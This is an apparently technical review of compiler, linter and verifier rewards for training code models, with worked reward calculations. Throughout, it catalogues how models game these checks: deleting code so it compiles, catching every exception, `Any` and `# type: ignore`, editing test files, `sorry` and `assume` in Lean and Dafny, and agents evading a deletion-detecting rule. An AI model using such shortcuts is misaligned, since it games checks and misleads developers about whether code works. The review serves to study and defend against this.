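When Wynter asked the agents to review five changes that contained no fault, the largest model removed the feature in 5 of 25 runs. No one trained these agents on the checker, so the counts show their behavior before any reward reinforces it. Wynter's company sells the checker, but the agents in the first row never saw it.

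Catching every exception hides crashes. If the function's whole body sits inside a `try` block, the model only has to add two lines:

```
    except Exception:
        return 0.0
```

The original function crashes on every input, so the new version, which swallows the exception, always returns 0.0. The four-level reward rises from −0.6 to −0.3, although the function is no closer to being correct. The review criteria in *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, list swallowing unexpected exceptions among the faults to look for. The fault is therefore familiar, but *OmniCode* does not count how often agents commit it to avoid a penalty, so it remains hypothetical as a response to a reward.

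In Python, declaring a value as `Any` switches off type checking for it:

```
    count: Any = 0
    count = count + "1"
```

mypy now accepts both lines, and the second still crashes. REAL requires type annotations, but that doesn't by itself prevent this, because `Any` is an annotation. mypy has a separate option that reports it. In TypeScript projects, coding agents use the equivalent keyword `any` more often than human programmers do, though perhaps only for convenience. It is also hypothetical that a model would learn the habit from a type-checker reward.

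Finally, a comment can silence the warning:

```
    total = total + score
    count = count + "1"  # type: ignore
```

mypy skips errors on a line with this comment. Ruff and Pylint have comments of their own, `# noqa` and `# pylint: disable`. The documentation of a small tool, thai-lint's *Lazy Ignores Linter*, describes a rule that detects such comments when a coding agent adds them without a justification. Its developers probably met the problem in practice, but they publish no figures, and no training run has documented a model learning to do it.

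Models can take shortcuts with unit tests too. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a report on training coding agents, lists the shortcuts its developers found before they added defences. Agents edited the test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4%, and read the project's version history, which can contain the solution, at rates of 4.6% to 20.5%. An agent could also tamper with a linter's configuration file if it were able to edit it, and Wynter made the projects' rule files read-only.

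### What a reward for compiling teaches

These shortcuts are easiest to study in compile-error repair, where the model receives a program that doesn't compile, together with the compiler's message, and has to return a version that does. Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *CCrepairBench*, built a collection of faulty C++ programs for this task. They had a language model write programs meant to trigger each error in Microsoft's list of compiler errors, then compiled the programs to confirm that they did.

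Because a model can make a program compile by deleting whatever the compiler rejects, their reward also depends on a second language model that acts as a judge. The judge reads the faulty program, the error and the proposed repair, and puts the repair into one of four classes:

- *genuine fix*: the error is gone and the program still does what it did
- *trivial deletion*: the program compiles because the offending code is gone
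- *excessive modification*: the repair changes more than the error requires
- *invalid fix*: the error remains or a new one appears

The reward has two parts:

$$R = S_{judge} + S_{compile}$$

The judge score, *S*_judge, is 0.5 for a genuine fix and 0 for anything else. The compile score, *S*_compile, adds another 0.5 if the program compiles, but only when the judge has accepted the repair. A program that compiles because the model deleted the faulty line therefore gets 0.

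Sun and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with GRPO and varied the judge's share of the total reward. The table shows the results in percent.

| Training | Compiles | Genuine fix |
|---|---|---|
| none | 63.9 | 49.9 |
| supervised, on about 14,000 repairs by a larger model | 75.2 | 62.1 |
| reward for compiling only | 97.0 | 0.9 |
| judge's share 0.1 | 33.5 | 27.6 |
| judge's share 0.5 (the main method) | 81.9 | 70.8 |
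| judge's share 0.9 | 81.1 | 69.4 |

When rewarded only for compiling, the model produced code that compiled more often than that of any other model in the comparison, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama that reached 89.7%. But it made almost no genuine fixes, and Sun and colleagues found that 96% of its successful compilations came from deleting code. Even before training, at least 14% of the model's repairs compiled without being genuine, so GRPO had examples of the shortcut to reinforce. Deletion also works on almost any error, while a genuine repair has to fit the particular error.

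The row with a share of 0.1 is hard to explain. If the reward still required the judge's approval, a genuine fix that compiled would have received a far higher reward than anything else, yet the model compiled much less often than before training. Without that requirement, deletion should have received a high reward and the compile rate should have risen. Sun and colleagues don't discuss this, and the run may have gone wrong. The collapse under the compile-only reward is too large to be due to chance.

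The judge is also a weak point. Sun and colleagues asked five experts to classify 100 repairs and compared the judge's classes with the experts' most common choice. The judge scored 0.602, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and the experts scored 0.592 against each other. Sun and colleagues conclude that the judge is reliable, but it is about as reliable as one expert, and the experts often disagreed. The judge also produces the genuine-fix figures in the table, so a repair it wrongly classes as genuine raises both the reward and those figures.

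### The same reward in a large codebase

Li and colleagues repeated the compile-only experiment with an agent that repairs failed builds from Tencent's internal software. They used a 30-billion-parameter model, 1,110 training cases and 400 test cases. The compile rate rose quickly and then fell back, while the share of correct repairs stayed level or dropped slightly. Unlike the smaller model, this one didn't settle on deleting code. This may be because deleting code in a large project often breaks other files that use it, so the shortcut fails more often.

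Their own reward also uses a judge, which compares the agent's change with the developer's actual repair. A change that doesn't compile gets 0, one that compiles but doesn't match the developer's repair in function gets 0.5, and one that compiles and matches it gets 1. A deletion that compiles therefore earns at least 0.5, unlike in *CCrepairBench*.

GRPO turns this difference into weights. Suppose the model makes eight attempts to fix one error. Three are genuine repairs that compile, one is a deletion that compiles, and four fail both the compiler and the judge.

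| Reward | Each genuine repair | The deletion | Each failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| compiling only | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Sun and colleagues | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Li and colleagues | +1.21 | +0.13 | −0.94 |

The middle level matters more when the model can't repair the error at all. If one attempt deletes the code and the other seven fail, the deletion gets a weight of +2.65 under the reward of Li and colleagues, the same as under a compile-only reward. The reward of Sun and colleagues gives every attempt a weight of zero.

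Li and colleagues defend the middle level because it separates partial progress from complete failure early in training, when correct repairs are rare. Their evidence is thin. Without the middle level, accuracy was 47.5% instead of 48.0%, a difference of two test cases out of 400, and the compile rate was 84.25% instead of 87.75%, a difference of 14. About 30% of the attempts in this part of training still compiled without matching the developer's repair.

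A step reward helped more. The judge scored each of the agent's steps on whether it moved towards the repair, and these scores determined each step's weight in the loss. Accuracy rose from 48.0% to 53.0% (20 more test cases), and the average number of steps fell from 23.5 to 17.0.

### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Developers often add a compiler or linter reward as a hint, to guide the model towards programs that pass the tests. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which hints can't change the best *policy*, the rule a learner uses to choose its actions. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on their paper, uses a bicycle example to illustrate how a hint can change the best policy.

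In one example, a bicycle loses 1 point for every move and gains 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move towards the goal now earns a net 2 points and a move away still loses 1, so the bicycle can score more by riding in circles forever than by reaching the goal. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle did circle its starting point, at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

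The remedy is to charge for moving away as much as the designer pays for moving closer. Ng, Harada and Russell give each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its *potential*. The extra reward for a move from *s* to *s′* is the potential of the new state, multiplied by the discount, minus the potential of the old one:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For a model that writes code, the state is the task and the program so far, and the action *a* is the next token. If γ is 1, the potentials of all the intermediate states cancel when we add up the extra rewards:

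$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The theorem also requires the potential of the end state to be zero when γ is 1. The extra reward then totals −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on the task, so it can't change how programs for the same task rank. Every policy's expected reward shifts by the same amount, so the same policies are best with or without the extra reward, and near-best policies stay near-best.

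An ordinary linter bonus doesn't have this form. It gives a finished program more reward for having fewer messages, so two programs for the same task can get different totals, which no choice of Φ can produce. Spreading the bonus over individual edits doesn't change this. Zhang's reward for each edit, for example, still adds up to more when fewer diagnostics remain at the end.

Linter penalties would count as potential-based shaping only if the last step cancelled whatever they had contributed to the reward. Suppose the potential is −0.1 for each message in the code so far. A line that causes a message lowers the reward by 0.1 immediately. If the finished program has two messages, the last step adds 0.2 back. The linter then affects when the model receives reward, but not the total.

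Such a reward can speed up learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, it has the same effect as starting the learner with different estimates of how good each action is. It would have no effect with standard GRPO, because it would add the same amount to the reward of every program in a group, and that amount cancels out.

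The theorem therefore doesn't help a developer who wants fewer warnings for their own sake, because that developer wants the best policy to change. They need an ordinary bonus and a defence against its shortcuts. The theorem also guarantees only that the best policy stays the same, so if editing the tests is the best policy without the linter, it remains the best policy with shaping.

### A stub that beats a real attempt

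Suppose a reward gives 0.7 for passing all tests and up to 0.3 for the lint score, which runs from 0 to 1. A stub without any lint messages fails every test and earns:

$$0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.30$$

A real attempt at the same problem passes 30% of the time and has an average lint score of 0.2, because it contains more code for the linter to complain about. On average it earns:

$$0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.27$$

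The stub earns more on average than a real attempt, so training pushes the model towards it. With these lint scores, the real attempt would earn more if it passed more than about 34% of the time, or if the weight on lint were below about 0.27. On a problem the model never solves, each real attempt earns 0.06, a fifth of what the stub earns.

If the model tidies its real attempts until their lint score is above 0.3, without passing fewer tests, they earn more than the stub. REAL's combined reward has the same weakness, yet its models learned to write correct and clean code. The outcome probably depends on whether the model tries tidy solutions often enough before it finds the stub.

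### Comparing the defences

The table compares four defences against the five shortcuts.

| Shortcut | Count lint only when tests pass | Forbid suppression comments | Limit the size of an edit | Compare with a reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trivial program | stops it | no effect | stops it if it replaces much code | stops it |
| deleting code | stops it if a test needs the code | no effect | misses small deletions | stops it |
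| catching every exception | stops it if a test reaches the error | no effect | usually misses it | usually stops it |
| `Any` | no effect on programs that pass | no effect, unless the ban includes `Any` | misses it | depends on what it compares |
| suppression comment | no effect on programs that pass | stops it | misses it | depends on what it compares |

Counting lint only when the tests pass is the simplest defence where tests exist. In the example, the stub would earn 0 and the real attempt 0.21 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.228. But the linter then contributes nothing on problems the model can't yet solve, where a hint would be most useful. This defence also depends on the tests being hard to cheat. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes running each submission's tests in a separate environment, so that the agent's changes to its own environment couldn't affect the result. A judge then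 examined the submissions that passed, and those it classed as successful hacks got no reward.

Forbidding suppression comments is an easy way to remove one shortcut, but it also removes a legitimate tool. A model that can't silence a false alarm has to rewrite correct code or accept the penalty. *CodeCureAgent* (2025), a system that repairs warnings from the analyser SonarQube, has a language model decide whether each warning is real and adds a comment only to silence false alarms. *AgenticTyper* (2026), which adds types to old JavaScript projects, has agents insert suppression comments where they can't remove an error without changing what the program does. If the error is a real bug, the comment marks it for a person to review. thai-lint instead requires every suppression to have a human-approved justification at the top of the file. A training run with thousands of programs per hour has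 no person to approve suppressions, so a language model would have to judge them.

A limit on the size of an edit prevents a model from replacing a whole file with a stub, much as CoTran's length factor penalises dummy programs, but it does little to prevent small deletions. In `mean_passing`, deleting line 9 and making the correct repair, `count = count + 1`, each change one line. Wynter told the agents that worked without the checker to keep their changes minimal, and they still removed features in up to 44 of 125 runs. *CCrepairBench* treats excessive modification as a separate class for its judge, but doesn't test how much this class contributes.

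Comparing with a reference covers the most shortcuts, but someone has to supply the reference. Li and colleagues used developers' repairs with every unnecessary change removed, so that the judge wouldn't treat unrelated edits as required. RLCF's discriminator makes a looser comparison. *AgenticTyper* uses the original program as the reference. After each edit, a script translates the TypeScript into JavaScript and compares the result with the translation of the original. If they differ, the agent gets a warning that it has changed the program's behaviour. This check needs no tests or judge, but it suits only tasks that shouldn't change behaviour. It also can't detect `any`, because type annotations disappear in the translation.

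Wynter's rule makes a very simple comparison with an earlier version of the code and reports only missing or empty files. It raised the share of runs with a repair that compiled and kept the feature from 54% to 69% for the small model and from 70% to 90% for the medium one. For the large model, the rise from 85% to 93% could be due to chance. The cost per change rose by between 13% and 42%. Agents also found ways around the rule. In 21 of the 202 Python repairs that Wynter checked, across all settings, the agent had kept the file but deleted the function that the change was meant to add. Eight of these came from runs with the rule active.

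## Can a stricter checker certify that a step is right?

A function that always returns 0.0 can satisfy a compiler because compilers check so little. Stricter checkers can confirm that a program meets a written specification on every possible input, and researchers have begun to use their results as rewards.

### What acceptance guarantees

The table orders five checkers by how much an accepted program guarantees.

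| Checker | What acceptance rules out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Python's parser | text that is not valid Python | a crash on the first line |
| compiler for Java or TypeScript | most operations on the wrong kind of value | a division by zero, an endless loop, a wrong answer |
| Rust compiler | also, outside code marked as unsafe, the use of freed memory and conflicting access to the same data | a crash with an error message, a wrong answer |
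| Dafny, a program verifier | any breach of the written specification, on any input | anything the specification leaves out |
| Lean, a proof assistant | any gap in the proof of the stated theorem | a theorem that doesn't say what its author meant |

The stricter checkers need more from whoever writes the program. This Dafny method, modelled on an example by Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, finds the first position of `x` in a list, or returns the list's length if `x` is missing:

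```
method FirstIndex(s: seq<int>, x: int) returns (i: int)
  ensures 0 <= i <= |s|
  ensures i < |s| ==> s[i] == x
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> s[k] != x
{
  i := 0;
  while i < |s| && s[i] != x
  {
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The three `ensures` lines are the specification. Dafny turns them into logical conditions, called *proof obligations*, and an automatic solver tries to prove each one. The method is correct for every input, but Dafny rejects it because the solver can't work out what stays true while the loop runs. The programmer has to add two *invariants*, facts that hold before and after every pass: `i` never exceeds the length of the list, and no element before position `i` equals `x`. A strict checker may therefore reject correct code only because the proof is incomplete.

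Lean checks proofs of theorems. The theorems can be about programs, but most reinforcement learning with Lean has used mathematics. A Lean proof is usually a sequence of *tactics*, commands that each transform what remains to be proved. Lean reports the position of each error, so its output can be used to judge every tactic.

### From verdicts to step labels

This Lean proof has one mistake (the numbers only count lines):

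```
1  theorem squares (a b : ℤ) (h : a + b = 0) : a ^ 2 = b ^ 2 := by
2    have h1 : 0 ≤ a ^ 2 := sq_nonneg a
3    have h2 : a = b := by linarith
4    rw [h2]
```

The theorem on line 1 is that two integers whose sum is zero have equal squares. Line 2 is the true but unhelpful fact that a square is never negative. Line 3 is the claim that `a` equals `b`, which is false for 1 and −1, and Lean reports an error there. Line 4 replaces `a` with `b` and would finish the proof if line 3 were true. The fix is to write `a = -b` on line 3 and end with the tactic `ring`, which does the remaining algebra.

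The usual rule treats steps before the first error as valid and the rest as failed. Under this rule, line 2 passes and lines 3 and 4 fail. Line 4 has no error of its own, but it depends on an unproved claim.

Lu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4*, used this rule to train a verifier, a model that predicts whether each step is correct, for translations of mathematics from ordinary language into Lean. For comparison, they trained a second verifier with the same label for every step, based on whether the whole translation compiled. In the last round of training, the verifier with step labels picked a translation that compiled from several candidates 41.1%, 33.3% and 37.1% of the time on three test sets, compared with 39.1%, 31.3% and 35.1% for the other verifier. The gap was within 0.02 points of 2 in five of the six comparisons and 3.02 points in the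 other, which is surprisingly regular for separately trained models. Lu and colleagues used the verifier to select data for further fine-tuning, so they did not test step labels as rewards.

### A reward for every tactic

Reinforcement learning with Lean often gives one reward for the finished proof, as in *Leanabell-Prover* (2025). *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) adds a reward for each tactic. If Lean accepts the whole proof, every tactic scores 1. If the proof fails, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the tactic with the error and all later ones score −0.1.

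They trained with GRPO on groups of four proofs. Write *g* for the outcome of a proof (1 if Lean accepts it, otherwise 0), *ḡ* for the group's average outcome, *σ* for the spread of the outcomes and *φ* for the tactic's score. The weight of a token is then:

$$A_t = \frac{g-\bar g}{\sigma} + \begin{cases}\varphi-\bar g & \text{if the token is the first of its tactic}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

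Suppose one proof in the group succeeds. The outcome part is +1.73 for the successful proof and −0.58 for the others. The first token of each tactic then gets these weights:

| Tactic | Outcome part | Tactic part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| in the successful proof | +1.73 | +0.75 | +2.48 |
| in a failed proof, before the first error | −0.58 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
| in a failed proof, from the first error on | −0.58 | −0.35 | −0.93 |

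The weights differ little between valid and invalid steps. Most of the tactic part depends on whether the whole proof succeeded, and a valid step in a failed proof still loses probability. If all four proofs fail, the outcome part gives no signal and only the tactic scores remain, much like RLTF's line penalty on problems where every program crashes.

A proof that takes Lean more than 15 seconds to check counts as failed, but its tactics score 0, so it is penalized slightly less than one that fails quickly. Kim and Yun also relate their scores to potential-based rewards, but they don't claim that the guarantee from the previous section applies. It doesn't, because the same opening tactic scores 1 or −0.05 depending on how the proof ends, so its score is not a change in potential between fixed states.

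The tests used MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, and ProofNet, which comes from undergraduate textbooks. The table shows results in percent for STP-Lean, a prover with seven billion parameters.

| Training | MiniF2F pass@32 | pass@64 | ProofNet pass@32 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 55.9 | 56.7 | 17.2 | 19.1 |
| outcome reward only | 55.7 | 57.9 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| outcome and tactic rewards | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
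| the same, tactic reward on all its tokens | 56.3 | 57.8 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| the same, without the first-error rule | 56.4 | 58.2 | 17.4 | 18.3 |
| the same, −0.1 for every tactic in a failed proof | 57.7 | 58.7 | 17.6 | 18.1 |

Tactic rewards improved results by up to 1.4 points over training with the outcome reward alone, or about three of MiniF2F's 244 test problems and about two of ProofNet's 186. With a second prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, they added between 0.4 and 1.0 points. The standard deviations are mostly between 0.2 and 1.0 points, so no single gain is convincing, but tactic rewards did better in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the eighth.

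Rewarding only the first token of a tactic worked better than spreading the reward over the whole tactic. The first token usually names the tactic, such as `have` or `rw`, and Kim and Yun argue that this choice determines the structure of what follows.

### Rejected steps are often sound

Lean accepts a step only if it can check every detail, so it rejects some steps that a mathematician would accept. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They had Claude models write proofs in which each sentence came with its Lean counterpart, and used Lean's results to label the sentences. A second model then sorted the failures into errors in the mathematics and errors only in the Lean code.

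To check the labels, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5, read a sample of the proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed only one of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. For failures related to the Lean code, such as rewriting an equation in the wrong direction, it judged the failing step sound in 77% to 93% of cases. The researchers dropped those proofs. For the two most common kinds of mathematical error, it still judged 13 of 30 steps sound. These figures are approximate because the judge is a language model, but they suggest that Lean's acceptance of a step is much more reliable than its rejection.

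The labels were still useful. A verifier with four billion parameters, trained on 10,264 of these proofs, judged every step correctly in 74.7% of proofs on the project's own benchmark, compared with 60.3% for the same model trained on human step labels. Training on the proofs also gave better results on three of four outside benchmarks. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may come from training on proofs, since the human-labelled data consisted of short solutions with final answers.

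In reinforcement learning, a false rejection matters more when Lean is used to judge the reasoning than when the desired output is Lean code, because code that Lean rejects would be useless anyway.

### A valid step may lead nowhere

Line 2 of the example is valid but doesn't help the proof. Kim and Yun give a larger case from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem asks which functions *f* on the integers satisfy a certain equation for all *a* and *b*. Their trained model applied the equation to nine pairs of small numbers and simplified the results. It then called `omega`, a tactic that solves linear problems about whole numbers, but `omega` failed because the goal involves an unknown function.

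All the steps before `omega` were valid, so they received only the mild score for valid steps in a failed proof. The mistake was a plan that could not have worked, but the largest penalty fell on `omega`, the tactic that exposed it. Lean checks whether a step follows from what came before, not whether it brings the proof closer to the end.

*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) tested rewards that come closer to measuring usefulness. One compares the number of open goals, the statements that remain to be proved, before and after each tactic:

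$$R = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{goals after}}{\text{goals before}}\right)$$

The prover, Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill with seven billion parameters, solved 63.1% of MiniF2F within 32 attempts before training and 68.4% after training with a plain success-or-failure reward. Adding the goal reward lowered this to 67.2%. A reward for powerful automatic tactics gave 68.0%, and one based on the number of tactics gave 69.2%. Each of these three results differs from the plain reward's by three problems or fewer.

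The number of open goals is a poor measure of progress. Splitting "*A* and *B*" into two goals is often the right move, but it raises the count and earns no extra reward. The extra rewards also applied only to successful proofs, so they couldn't help on theorems the model never proved.

### What the statement leaves out

Lean and Dafny check a proof or program against a formal statement, but they don't check that the statement is the intended one. Lu and colleagues had experts review 60 machine translations of theorems, all with formal statements that compiled. The experts judged 75% of the statements faithful to the original when the translated proof also compiled, and 50% when it didn't.

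Ma and colleagues found a similar gap in software repair. Their model had to fix a bug in a Python project and write a small program, to be checked by a verifier, that models the required behaviour. The published rates fit a test set of 109 bugs. On that assumption, 83 of the small programs passed the verifier before this training, but only 65 of the fixes passed the project's hidden tests, so at least 18 verified programs came with a fix that failed the tests.

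Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands for a missing proof. If the example's line 3 ended in `sorry` instead of `by linarith`, Lean would accept the false claim, line 4 would complete the proof, and the only message would be a warning. A reward based only on errors would give this proof the maximum score, so it needs a separate check that rejects `sorry`. Dafny's `assume` statement causes the same problem, because the solver treats the assumed condition as true.

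### Graded rewards from verifiers

The simplest reward based on Dafny is one score for the finished program, as in *Re:Form* (2025). Such a reward is hard to learn from if the model almost never succeeds. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) therefore gives partial credit for programs that build but don't verify. The untrained model's average reward was only 0.022, and it rose quickly in training. According to the paper, the rise measures success at the verifier's stages and doesn't necessarily mean progress on the original tasks.

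Ma and colleagues used Dafny's diagnostics in more detail. Before training on a problem, they count its proof obligations in five categories *c*, such as postconditions (the `ensures` lines) and safe array access. If *N*_c is the count for a category, *e*_c the number of failures that Dafny reports in it and *w*_c its weight, the score for partial success is:

$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c\,\max(0,\,N_c-e_c)/N_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

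The sums cover only categories that occur in the problem. A program that verifies completely gets a bonus of 2. The penalty is 1 for changing the specification, which also forfeits the bonus, and 3 for using `assume` or a similar device. Because the counts are fixed in advance, the model can't score points by adding trivial invariants of its own.

Here is how the scheme would score some answers to the `FirstIndex` task, if only its three postconditions counted:

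| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| the correct loop with both invariants | 3 |
| the single line `i := 0;` | 0.67 |
| the correct loop without invariants | 0.33 |
| a program that verifies because it weakens the specification | 0 |
| a program that verifies because it uses `assume` | −2 |

The scheme ranks cheating below honest attempts, but the one-line stub still scores higher than the correct loop without invariants. Returning 0 violates only the second postcondition, while Dafny can't prove the first or the third for the loop. Ma and colleagues partly fix this with a second model, trained only to write proof annotations such as invariants. It rewrites the annotations in each submission, which keeps the higher of its scores before and after the rewrite. If this model supplies the two missing invariants, the correct loop scores 3.

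A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on two tasks. In annotation repair, the model gets a correct program and writes only the annotations. In code generation, it writes both the program and the annotations. The table shows the percentage of test programs that verified without cheating.

| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| none | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| supervised, on reference solutions | 60.9 | 53.2 |
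| 1 if the program verifies, otherwise 0 | 75.2 | 71.0 |
| graded score | 76.7 | 93.5 |

In code generation, the graded score beat the yes/no reward by 22.5 points, about 28 of what appear to be 124 test programs. Training with the graded score still reached 88.7% without the second model. In annotation repair, the graded score beat the yes/no reward by only 1.5 points. Ma and colleagues explain that a yes/no reward gives no signal when every attempt in a group fails. This explanation is incomplete, because the untrained model solved about two thirds of the problems in each task, so the missing signal should affect both. Ma and colleagues report one run per reward. They also chose the best checkpoint by its score on the test programs, which inflates all the trained results, but a gap of 28 programs is too large to be explained by these choices.

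There is less evidence for Rust. *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the compiler only as a first check. After that, the reward is the share of tests passed, or −1 if none pass, together with a learned score for the model's reasoning. No published method seems to grade programs by their ownership errors. However, Ma and colleagues tested their Dafny-trained model on Verus, a Rust verifier they had not used in training, and its success rate in code generation rose from 17.2% to 36.6%.

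### Did stricter checking make step rewards work better?

Kim and Yun's tactic rewards produced gains similar in size to those from RLTF's line penalty, which were about one point at most. The tasks and models differ too much for a precise comparison, but Lean's more exact verdicts did not produce a clearly larger gain.

The best evidence on why is in the last row of Kim and Yun's results table, for a run that gave every tactic in a failed proof the same score, so the position of the error had no effect on training. The version that uses the position scored 0.6 points lower and 0.5 points higher than this run on MiniF2F, and 1.0 and 0.9 points higher on ProofNet. Knowing where a proof failed therefore helped solve at most about two more problems. The effect may be small because the scores of −0.05 and −0.1 are close together, but lowering the second to −0.5 left the MiniF2F results almost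 the same and reduced the ProofNet results by 1.0 and 0.4 points.

Ma and colleagues' much larger gain in code generation came from a graded score for the whole attempt. They gave every token in an attempt the same weight, even though Dafny reports the position of each obligation it can't prove. They did not test whether penalizing the tokens at those positions would increase the gain.
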